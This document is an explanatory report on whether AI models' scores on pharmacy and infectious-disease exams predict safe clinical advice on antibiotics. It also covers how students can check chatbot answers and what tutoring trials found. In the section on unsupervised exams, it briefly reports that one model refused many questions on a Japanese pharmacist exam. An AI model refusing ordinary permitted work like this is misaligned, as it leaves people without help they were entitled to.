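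None of the three replies refutes the objection to the hidden premise. Researchers can check whether people who do well on a licensing exam also do well in later practice, but those results are about people, not models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that their data support the scoring of the models' answers but do not test clinical competence. The same is true of the November study, where even a perfect score on unseen questions would not have shown how the model performs on real cases.

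The objection doesn't show that models are incompetent, and a model could be better in practice than its exam score suggests. To settle the question, researchers would need an outside criterion of the kind Alaa and colleagues propose. Researchers would match exam questions to the records of similar patients and check whether a model's accuracy on the questions predicts its accuracy on the records.

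## From exam questions to treating infections

The invented cefepime question gives the candidate the patient's age, weight and creatinine, the name of the bacterium and a drug that works against it. A doctor who admits a man with fever and a cough has few of these facts. The laboratory usually needs two or three days to identify the bacterium and test drugs against it. Treatment for pneumonia in hospital often has to start before then, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*. This is called empirical treatment, and it depends on an informed guess about the cause.

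### What a real patient adds

The guess depends on where the patient is. Suppose ceftazidime works against 95% of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* strains in one hospital and 70% in another. It would then fail to cover this bacterium six times as often at the second hospital. A model without the local figures can't account for that difference.

Other facts may be missing or misleading. A record may list only "penicillin allergy", which could mean a mild childhood rash or a reaction that nearly killed the patient, and the safe choices differ. The kidney formula assumes a steady creatinine level. If the man's creatinine rose from 0.9 to 2.8 mg/dL in two days, his kidneys are probably working much worse than the 25 millilitres per minute the formula gives. On a ward, somebody has to look up the earlier results to find out whether the level is steady, which an exam writer would state in the question.

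The patient's other medicines can also rule out a drug. Meropenem is a common choice for severe infections, but it sharply lowers the blood level of valproate, an epilepsy medicine, and can bring back seizures. When the laboratory results arrive, the doctor may switch to a drug that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria, replace a drug that doesn't work, or stop treatment. If the patient is getting worse, the original diagnosis may be wrong, or a surgeon may need to drain an abscess that antibiotics can't reach.

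Incomplete records can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model looked for bloodstream infections caused by central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into large veins. Among patients who had no such infection, the model correctly ruled it out in only 35% when it had partial records, and in 75% when the missing information was added.

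Some considerations never appear in the record. In *Preparing Pharmacy Students to Lead in the Age of AI*, from the University of California, San Francisco School of Pharmacy, the university's infectious disease pharmacist Conan MacDougall says that models can name the best drug in the guidelines but can't weigh a patient's living situation or preferences. MacDougall adds that antibiotics differ from other medicines because treating one patient can affect another by encouraging resistance.

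### Whether 10% wrong answers mean 10% wrong treatments

Yesil warns about a 10% error rate in a clinical pharmacy, assuming that the exam's error rate carries over to patients. The rate per patient could be higher because each patient requires several decisions. Suppose treatment involves five decisions (diagnosis, drug, dose, duration and follow-up tests), and a model gets each one wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. It would then make at least one error for 41% of patients.

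The rate of harm could still be below 10%, because many errors make no difference and colleagues catch others. The table continues the example under the assumption that a quarter of the errors could harm the patient and a pharmacist catches four out of five of those.

| Outcome in the invented example | Number per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 |
| Patients with at least one wrong decision | 41 |
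| Errors that could harm a patient | 12.5 |
| Harmful errors that nobody catches | 2.5 |

A model's error rate also depends on the mix of cases. Exam writers include rare and difficult problems, while much hospital work is routine. A model that is right on 98% of routine questions and 82% of hard ones would score 90% on an exam with equal numbers of each. If 90% of the decisions on a ward are routine and the rest are hard, its error rate there would be only 3.6%, provided it receives the same information as in the exam.

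Results for GPT-4 allow a rough comparison between exam performance and the treatment of real patients. In the pooled results of Cheverko and colleagues, models of its generation got about 18% of biomedical multiple-choice questions wrong. Gorenshtein and colleagues summarise a study that gave GPT-4 the details of 44 real patients with bacteria in their blood. It made the right diagnosis for 59% and suggested appropriate empirical treatment for 64%. The researchers rated 16% of its management plans as potentially harmful. The exam error rate was therefore about half the rate of inappropriate treatment (36%) and close to the rate of potential harm. Nothing suggests that other models or infections would show the same ratios.

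Doctors also make errors, so a fair test compares the chatbots with doctors. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a study that tested six chatbots on written cases and judged them against national guidelines in Ireland, the UK, the USA and Norway. The general practitioners in the study followed national guidelines in 58% to 92% of their prescriptions. The chatbots were 88% to 100% accurate in prescribing antibiotics, but less reliable at following each country's guidelines on which drug to use, especially Norway's.

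### The 2024 study of specialist questions

Well before the November study, pharmacists tested GPT-3.5 on the kind of questions that hospital staff ask infectious disease pharmacists. For *Let's Have a Chat*, Kufel, Hanrahan and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 such questions, covering drug choice, dosing, interactions, resistance and microbiology. GPT-3.5 answered in free text, and five specialist pharmacists rated every answer.

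The specialists called 41.8% of the answers useful, meaning that a reader would need no other source. On scales from 0 to 10, the median ratings were 7 for correctness, 8 for safety and 5 for completeness, so the main fault was omission. A multiple-choice exam can't detect omissions because the exam writer has already written out the full answer.

The specialists found 46% of the answers to easy questions useful and 35% of the answers to hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they rated the answers to easy questions as safer. Their agreement on which answers were useful was only fair, so the 41.8% figure depends partly on who did the rating.

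GPT-3.5 was already an old model when the study appeared. MacDougall, one of the researchers, told UCSF School of Pharmacy that others had repeated the test with a newer version and found about 90% of its answers useful. MacDougall still worries that it takes an expert to work out which 10% are wrong.

### Four models and three hospital residents

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on exam questions and on real cases. They compared DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three residents (doctors in training) at a hospital in Hangzhou, China. The models gave their answers between 1 and 17 October 2025.

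The 250 exam questions came from the official practice book for the Chinese infectious disease qualification. The researchers classed 207 as low-order, including simple patient cases. The other 43 were long case analyses, worth 215 points in total, with penalties for wrong selections.

| | Low-order questions | Long case analyses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 62.1% |
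| Residents | 88.4% | 76.5% |
| Grok 3 | 87.9% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 87.4% | 54.5% |

All four models scored close to 90% on the low-order questions, much like the models in the November study, but scored well below the residents on the long cases. Neither set of differences was statistically significant (p = 0.54 and p = 0.10). With 43 long cases and three residents, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

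Many of the errors on low-order questions were about tuberculosis: 17 of ChatGPT-5's 26, 16 of Grok 3's 25 and 14 of Gemini's 21, but only seven of DeepSeek-R1's 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on Western text are weaker on a disease that is more common in China. But they tested DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese and the other three in English, so translation could explain part of the gap. The residents also made half of their errors on tuberculosis, which suggests that some of these questions were just hard.

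In the second part of the study, two senior doctors wrote summaries of ten real cases, including infections of the brain, lungs, spine, eye and blood. The models and the residents proposed a diagnosis, further tests and a treatment for each. Three doctors with more than ten years' experience then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had produced them. They also rated answers the residents gave with the models' help.

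| Average rating out of 5 | Models alone | Residents alone | Residents with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all stages | 4.48 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| Accuracy of treatment | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.50 |
| Completeness, all stages | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.90 |

When the residents saw the models' answers, completeness was significantly higher than for either the residents or the models alone. The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.19). For treatment, the decision that matters most to the patient, the residents' accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. If the residents worked through each case alone before they saw the models' answers, some of the improvement may have come from considering the case a second time.

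The senior doctors had also done much of the hard work before the test began by reading the records, choosing the relevant facts and putting them in order. The models never had to identify test results missing from a chart, and nobody used their answers to treat a patient.

### A dangerous answer behind a good average

One of the ten patients had chronic lung disease and developed pneumonia after influenza. The patient got worse despite antiviral and antibacterial drugs, and new patches appeared in the lungs. Doctors should suspect invasive aspergillosis, a mould infection of the lungs, in such a patient. According to research that Wu and colleagues cite, the infection probably affects 10% to 20% of critically ill influenza patients, and about half of those who get it die.

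Neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Grok 3 included it among their three most likely diagnoses. The researchers then supplied two more results: antibodies against the mould at about four times the upper limit of normal, and traces of its DNA in fluid from the lungs. Grok 3 still advised against immediate antifungal treatment unless the patient worsened or a scan showed particular changes, although the patient had already worsened.

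Grok 3's treatment plans nevertheless had an average safety rating of 4.40 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.26. Each of the ten ratings was a whole number, the median of the three doctors' scores. To produce that average and spread, either one plan was rated 1 and the rest 4 or 5, or two plans were rated 2 and the rest 5. So at least one plan was rated unsafe, despite the high average.

The exam scores did not predict this. Grok 3 had the best score of the four models on the long case analyses but the lowest safety rating for treatment. ChatGPT-5 had the worst exam score and the highest safety rating, 4.80. With only ten cases, these differences may be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the exam can identify the safer model. If the aspergillosis case was Grok 3's only serious failure, its failure rate was one in ten (95% interval, 2% to 40%).

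### Reviewing antibiotic prescriptions

A study of antibiotic prescriptions from July 2026 found that three AI models scored higher on practical cases than on an exam. According to Drug Topics' *Large Language Models Support Antimicrobial Stewardship Pharmacy Services* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave the models a 100-point exam on Chinese antibiotic guidelines and then asked them to review 20 real prescriptions that contained errors. The models averaged 86 on the exam and 92.3 on the prescriptions. The article identifies them as DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen but doesn't give their versions.

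The two scores come from different tasks, so the higher one doesn't show that the models are better at practice than at theory. The models did especially well at spotting contradictions, such as an antibiotic prescribed without a matching diagnosis. The prescription and the listed diagnoses are both written down, so a mismatch between them is easier to find than a fact that nobody recorded. The models often struggled with the rules of individual hospitals.

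All 20 prescriptions were faulty, so the test could not show how often the models would flag a sound one. If a model flagged 90% of faulty prescriptions and 20% of sound ones, then in a hospital where 100 of 1,000 prescriptions are faulty, it would raise 90 correct alerts and 180 false ones. Two out of three alerts would be wrong, and pharmacists might start to ignore them.

Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, published the pneumonia study in August 2026, using records from 331 patients at two hospitals in Beijing. Their best system combined DeepSeek-V3 with the five most similar earlier cases, passages from treatment guidelines, and rules written by doctors. The model received the admission notes and seven measures of liver and kidney function. Two experienced lung doctors decided what the correct treatment would have been.

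The researchers scored the model on each patient by dividing the number of drugs that it and the doctors both chose by the number that either chose. If the doctors chose drugs A and B and the model chose A and C, the score would be one third. The average score was 76% for 70 patients at the first hospital, or 71% when the dose, frequency and route also had to match. For 98 patients at the second hospital, the averages were 86% and 85%.

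The second hospital may have been an easier test. Quinolones, one family of antibiotics, made up 72% of the antibiotics used there, compared with 53% in the first hospital's test group. A model can score well in such a hospital by favouring the usual drugs. The scoring can also be too strict, since it gives no credit for a different treatment that would have worked just as well.

### RxBench and the pharmacists

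*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared models directly with practising pharmacists. Its test, RxBench, covers 14 kinds of prescription error, such as a wrong dose, a harmful interaction or a drug the patient is allergic to. It contains 1,150 questions with one right answer, 230 with several and 879 that require a short written answer. The researchers tested 18 models on the full set and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals.

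On the 51 single-choice questions in the shared test, the three most senior pharmacists averaged 90.2% (46 correct). Grok-4-0709 scored 94.1% (48 correct), and Qwen3-235B-A22B and Gemini-2.5-flash each scored 92.2% (47 correct).

The researchers report that Grok's lead over the senior pharmacists was statistically significant by McNemar's test. But a two-question lead on 51 questions can't be significant in a single paired comparison. They may have pooled the pharmacists' individual answers, which would count each of Grok's answers more than once. The results are better evidence that the best models matched senior pharmacists on these questions than that they surpassed them.

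The written questions were much harder for both the models and the pharmacists. Each model or pharmacist received a patient's details and a prescription, and had to name the type of error and suggest a correction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 scored highest, at 0.43, and Grok-4-0709 scored 0.39. The most senior pharmacists scored 0.32 and the most junior group scored 0.25. GPT-4o-2024-11-20 scored 0.23, below all the pharmacist groups.

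Grok's score fell from 94% with listed answers to 0.39 without them. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because an answer that named the wrong type of error got zero even if its proposed correction was sensible. The pharmacists' low scores also suggest that the marking was harsh. Still, the written task is closer to the job, since a pharmacist checking a prescription isn't given five possible faults to choose from.

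Even the written task leaves out much of a prescription review. The cases came from training textbooks, with the relevant facts already selected. Nobody had to find an old laboratory result, ask the patient what they actually take or call the prescribing doctor. The pharmacists took a two-hour closed-book exam, although at work they can look up a dose. Infections were only one of many areas covered. The test also ended with the answer, before any laboratory result could show that the treatment needed to change.

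### Errors in drug information

Three publications from 2026 describe what goes wrong when people ask chatbots about medicines. The first, the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, concerns OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes answers for clinicians. The company says that almost two-thirds of American physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the university found that it recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medicine. It also answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

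An answer can cite real research and still be wrong. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references the tool gave for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's medical claims, which was the problem with the miscarriage answer.

The second publication, *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* (Paola, 2026), is an Australian news report on Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The matching study, *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026), comes from New Zealand. In January and May 2024, the researchers asked both chatbots 20 questions that a medicines information service had already answered. Paola's report appeared in August 2026, so it describes products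 that were more than two years out of date.

In the first round, only four of Copilot's answers and two of Gemini's were complete enough to start managing the patient with no risk of harm. Most answers were incomplete, 13 from Copilot and 15 from Gemini. None carried a high risk of harm, and neither chatbot's performance had changed significantly by May.

The third publication, *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish and Chinese. GPT-4o scored highest, at 90.3%, just ahead of Llama-4-Maverick at 90.2% and DeepSeek-V3 at 89.6%. GPT-4.5 scored 87.4% and Grok-3 86.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lowest, at 77.9%.

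The models were most accurate at correcting myths about vaccines, averaging 93.0%. They averaged only 82.5% on dosing and recommendations, which made up about 42% of the questions. A model can therefore score well overall and still be less accurate on questions about what a nurse should inject.

Chen and colleagues also sorted 150 wrong answers by type. About half were too general because they did not account for a condition specific to the vaccine. Another 13% got the dosing interval wrong, 10% missed a reason not to give the vaccine, and 9% applied the wrong age rule. One answer missed that a pregnant patient should not receive a live vaccine. If a model with 90% accuracy made the same mix of errors, it would miss a reason not to vaccinate on about one question in 100.

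### How often and how badly

Accuracy measures only how often a chatbot is wrong. Two wrong answers that each lose one mark can cause very different amounts of harm if someone acts on them. The overdose that OpenEvidence recommended is a severe error because too much of some heart medicines can fatally disturb the heartbeat within hours. In the vaccine study, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over who needed three. A patient who followed that advice might be less well protected but could usually get the third dose later.

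Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and its ten errors are all harmless omissions. Model B answers 98 correctly, but both of its errors are fatal overdoses. Model A would score lower on an exam but be safer for a patient whose doctor followed every answer. In the New Zealand study, Copilot and Gemini resembled model A, because most of their answers had faults but none carried a high risk of harm.

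Severe errors are also harder to measure if they are rare. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice on 5% of questions would have about a 36% chance of giving none on a 20-question test. The New Zealand results are therefore compatible with a rate of dangerous advice that no hospital would accept.

Even a low rate of dangerous answers matters when a tool is widely used. If clinicians asked it a million questions a day and one answer in 10,000 recommended a dangerous dose, it would give 100 such answers daily. The number of patients harmed would depend on how many of those answers a doctor, pharmacist or nurse caught in time. An omission, such as Grok 3's missing antifungal, is harder to catch than an overdose because the prescription shows no wrong drug or dose for a pharmacist to question.

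### What the 2026 review found about real care

Few studies have tested models on real patient data. Gorenshtein and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 31 eligible studies that tested language models on decisions about infections. Ten used real clinical data, and the other 21 used invented or selected cases, which tend to be tidier than hospital records. The reviewers judged only seven of the 31 studies to have a low risk of bias. Twelve of the 31 did not compare the models with human experts.

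Across the studies of antibiotic use, models agreed with specialists about half the time. In two studies with 100 written cases each, agreement was 51%. It was higher for infections with Gram-positive bacteria (70%) than for those with Gram-negative bacteria (46%).

The reviewers found safety problems in 28 of the 31 studies. In one set of 84 cases involving blood cultures, 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'. Most of these errors were failures to order a heart scan when the infection might have reached the heart or blood vessels. In a much smaller test, GPT-4o chose the same antibiotics as the specialists for all seven patients but misjudged the precautions against spreading the infection in five of them, which a test of drug choice alone would have missed.

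In *Comparing large language models for antibiotic prescribing in different clinical scenarios*, models also did worse as cases became more complicated, particularly when the bacteria were difficult to treat. Even the best model, ChatGPT-o1, gave correct antibiotic advice in only 43 of 60 answers (71.7%).

Most of the models in the review were of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones probably do better. But the review's search ended before GPT-5.5 and the other models of June 2026 scored nearly perfectly on the Japanese pharmacist exam, so the review can't show whether those gains extend to patients. The Hangzhou and Beijing studies, which came out after the search, used real cases, but only from past records. Neither measured whether patients recover faster or have fewer side effects when their doctors use a model.

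## Checking a chatbot's answers when studying

A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, and students may not know enough to tell them apart. Suppose a chatbot answers the earlier cefepime question with the full dose and correctly explains that this is the usual dose for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A specialist would notice the patient's high creatinine and reject the answer, but a student who hasn't yet learned to adjust doses for weak kidneys would probably accept it. That student is also more likely to need help with the question.

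Voisey's *Pharmacology education in the AI epoch* describes workshops in which a paired exercise contrasts how a subject expert and a learner evaluate AI-written text.

### How many errors to expect

A student who asks 50 questions of a chatbot that is 90% accurate gets five wrong answers on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 answers are correct is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and after seven questions the student is more likely than not to have received a wrong answer. In practice, errors on related questions tend to occur together, so a student may get no wrong answers in one evening's revision and ten in another.

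A more accurate model reduces the problem. At 99% accuracy, close to GPT-5.5's score on the Japanese exam, a chatbot would make an average of one error in every two 50-question sessions, and about 60% of sessions would have none. But students who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

Practice questions with an official answer key are safer because the student can check the chatbot's choice at once. The student can't use the key to check the explanation, though, and Tan and colleagues found that a correct choice can come with an invalid explanation.

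### Asking a second model

The November study warned against relying on unverified answers. Independent verification means checking an answer against a source that is unlikely to share the chatbot's errors. Asking the same chatbot again is not enough, because at the levels of agreement that Ros-Arlanzón and colleagues measured on the infectious disease exam, a model with 90% accuracy would repeat at least two-thirds of its errors on a second attempt.

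A different model might be a better check. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options when it errs. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions, and both choose the same wrong option on 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 3 = 0.33%. They agree on 81.33% of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong about 0.33 ÷ 81.33 = 0.4% of the time.

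That figure rises quickly if the models tend to make the same errors.

| Relationship between the models' errors | Questions on which they agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, wrong options evenly spread | 81% | 0.4% |
| Correlation of 0.5, wrong options evenly spread | 87% | 2.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5, always the same wrong option | 91% | 6.0% |
| Identical errors | 100% | 10% |

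If two chatbots make identical errors, comparing their answers reveals no errors, and the student may trust the wrong answers more because both chatbots gave them. Disagreement is more useful because at least one chatbot must be wrong, so the student knows to look that question up. If their errors were independent, the chatbots would disagree on about nine of 50 questions.

Real models do share errors. In *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations*, Abbas, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave six models from five companies 93 sample questions from the British exams for eye specialists. The models scored between 82% and 98% on basic science and between 74% and 91% on clinical questions. On two questions, all six chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread, the chance of this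 happening on even one question would have been about one in a million.

One of these questions described a patient with slightly raised pressure in both eyes, a wasted optic nerve, poor vision and a family history of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. All six models recommended latanoprost, eye drops that lower the pressure. The right next step was an MRI scan of the brain and eye sockets, because several details did not fit glaucoma and something might have been pressing on the nerve. Two glaucoma specialists called the models' reasoning superficial. A student who consulted all six chatbots would have found them all agreeing on an answer that could delay the diagnosis of a tumour.

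The other question asked which feature was most likely in a patient with symptoms from a retinal dialysis, a tear at the outer edge of the retina. The models chose other signs of a blunt injury to the eye, while the answer key gave detachment of the central retina. Here the specialist review favoured the models' answer, since patients usually see a doctor before the centre detaches. When six models agree on an answer that differs from the key, that is therefore a good reason to consult a specialist, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

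Comparing answers from two models made by the same company is an especially weak check. ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5 agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.89 on the basic science questions and 0.94 on the clinical ones.

Students can catch some errors without an outside source by checking whether a chatbot's final answer matches its written reasoning. On the only question with an image, DeepSeek-V3 worked out the correct lens prescription in its reasoning but did not select the matching option.

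### Checking a guideline or drug reference

A student can check a chatbot's answer against the drug's official label, which can contain mistakes, but not ones caused by the chatbot misreading the question. For the cefepime question, the label has a table of doses for different levels of kidney function, though the student still has to calculate the patient's kidney function and read the right row. The student also has to open the label itself, because a chatbot's summary of it could repeat the original error, and a real source cited by the chatbot may not support its claim.

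The best source for checking a chatbot's answer depends on the type of claim. In *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*, Che and Liu (2026) propose that teachers give students a small set of sources, each matched to particular types of claim.

| Type of claim | Source to check |
|---|---|
| How a drug works | Course textbook, lecture material or an assigned review |
| Dose, route, warnings and reasons not to give the drug | Official drug label |
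| Which drug to choose for a disease | Current guideline or local protocol |
| Interactions, monitoring and special groups of patients | Curated drug database |
| Disputed or very recent claims | Original studies and high-quality reviews |

If sources conflict, the student notes the type and date of each and judges which is most authoritative, current and specific. The label takes priority on the safety of a particular product, and the guideline takes priority on the choice of treatment. Che and Liu want students to take unresolved conflicts to the teacher rather than pick the source that agrees with the chatbot.

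Checking sources is one of five steps in their framework for coursework that permits AI:

1. Define the task and record the tool, the prompt and the parts of the answer that were kept.
2. Check the important drug claims against the assigned sources.
3. Rebuild the drug's mechanism as a chain of causes and effects.
4. Test the answer against the details of the patient.
5. Revise the answer and explain what changed and why.

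Che and Liu illustrate the steps with an invented case. A 45-year-old with asthma uses a rescue inhaler and has newly diagnosed high blood pressure but no other heart or circulation problem. A chatbot recommends metoprolol, a beta-blocker, and calls it generally safe in asthma because it mainly blocks β1 receptors in the heart and has little effect on β2 receptors in the airways.

The textbook confirms that blocking β1 receptors lowers blood pressure. Research on breathing shows that the drug is only partly selective for β1, and less so at higher doses, so it can still narrow the airways and make the inhaler less effective. The 2024 guideline on high blood pressure does not recommend a beta-blocker as the usual first treatment for a patient like this one, so the revised answer is one of several other drug types, such as an ACE inhibitor. A student who had checked only the mechanism would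 have found the chatbot's answer broadly correct and kept it.

The whole procedure is too slow for every study question. For large classes, Che and Liu suggest checking three key claims, drawing one mechanism chain and writing a 100-word note on the revision. A student working alone also has to choose what to check. If five of 50 answers are wrong, a random check of three will include a wrong one only 28% of the time. Looking up doses, interactions and reasons not to give a drug makes more sense, because an error there could later harm someone.

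Che and Liu developed the framework from a review of 49 publications. Nobody has yet tested it in a classroom, so its effects on learning and on teachers' workload are unknown.

*Using generative AI to support revision and learning* (Marshall, 2026), published in the journal of Britain's Royal College of Pharmacy, offers students who revise on their own guidance on ways to use chatbots, how to write prompts that produce the desired content, and the problems of using chatbots to learn. Marshall also advises learners to be open about when they have used AI.

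### Whether students learn more with a chatbot

A student could check every answer and still learn little, for instance if they copied the corrected answers without first attempting the questions. Researchers therefore have to test what students can do afterwards without help.

*A Seven‐Step Framework for Structured ChatGPT‐Assisted Pharmacology Learning* (Roganović, Končar and Barać, 2026) describes a study in which students using ChatGPT had to check its answers. The participants were 104 third-year dental students in Belgrade who were learning how drugs act on the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, salivation and other automatic functions. Half volunteered to use ChatGPT-3.5 in the 2023–24 academic year, and the other half used the textbook. Their teacher had already tested the chatbot for errors on the topic. The ChatGPT group wrote their own prompts, checked the answers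 against at least two reliable sources, drew the mechanisms by hand and discussed the results in a seminar.

The ChatGPT group averaged 1.77 and the textbook group 1.45 (p = 0.0003) on a quiz of three open questions, marked from 0 to 2. The markers did not know which group a student belonged to. The gap was widest on questions that required students to connect a receptor with its effects inside the cell. The groups did not differ significantly in recalling drug names.

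The comparison cannot show that ChatGPT caused the difference. Roganović and colleagues matched each user with a nonuser who had similar grades and familiarity with digital tools, but the users had volunteered and may have been more motivated or studied for longer. The students took no quiz beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even if the programme helped, the drawing, the source checking or the seminar could have been the reason. A fairer test would randomly assign students to do the same activities with or without the chatbot.

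A randomized trial at the University of Maryland had a less encouraging result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reports on the trial, which included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains that 15 of the instructors were randomly chosen to add the tutor to their courses. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access to it lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. If grades follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

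Students with access also took part less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. About 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. This pattern is consistent with students learning less, but it doesn't show that they did.

Only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor. Bartanen (2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*) argues that such a large effect is implausible with so little use. If the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations came from the users, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Access might also have affected nonusers, or the two groups of instructors might have differed by chance, since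 there were only 30 instructors in total. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings.

A larger trial found the opposite. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They randomly assigned classes to introduce AI tools immediately or a term later. Each instructor designed tools for their own course, including practice tutors, coaches that asked guiding questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams without AI, typically supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

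Most of these instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. At Maryland, the tutor gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. This difference may help explain the opposite results, but the trials also differed in their courses, tools and support for teachers. Li and colleagues could not determine which of their many designs worked.

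AI tutoring can also match human tutoring on a narrow task. *StudentBench* (2026) reports equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutors on GRE questions, which are used in graduate school admissions. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. None of these results shows how well pharmacy students detect a chatbot's errors about infections.

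### What a 90% score means for unsupervised exams

A student who copies every question from an unsupervised online exam into a chatbot with 90% accuracy can expect a mark of about 90%, regardless of what they know. A student who reliably knows 60% of the answers and copies only the other questions could expect 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96%, if the model is equally accurate on those questions. Such marks are a poor measure of what the student knows, and honest classmates may get lower marks.

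A few years ago, copying a chatbot's answers was a bad strategy. *Head-to-head against AI, pharmacy students won* (University of Arizona Health Sciences, 2025) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 scored 53 on exams where pharmacy students scored 82. The 210 questions came from six exams in two courses, one on nonprescription medicines for problems such as heartburn and allergies, and the other on cardiology, neurology and critical care. Christopher Edwards, one of the researchers, wanted evidence to show students that they could do well by studying and did not necessarily need AI.

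The university publicised this result in August 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o mini had replaced ChatGPT 3.5. An average student on those exams would have lost 29 points by copying ChatGPT 3.5's answers. On an exam where students average 82% and a current model scores 90% or more, an average student would gain at least eight points by copying from the model.

Writing questions that are hard for chatbots does little to prevent copying in the long run. Chatbots scored high on the January 2026 Spanish exams even though the questions were new. Questions with diagrams used to prevent copying, but GPT-5.5 got nearly all of those on the Japanese exam right. Claude Fable 5 refused many questions on that exam, but a student could switch to another chatbot. Making questions more obscure would also make the exam a worse test of what pharmacists need to know.

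A supervised exam without access to AI avoids these problems but requires rooms and staff. Teachers can still use unsupervised quizzes for practice that doesn't count towards a grade. For coursework, Che and Liu would grade the source checks, the mechanism and the revision separately, so that a polished final answer cannot make up for missing work. They do not intend this as the main safeguard for high-stakes closed-book exams, and a student could also ask a chatbot to write the revision note. A short conversation in which the student defends the choice of drug and dose would be harder to fake.
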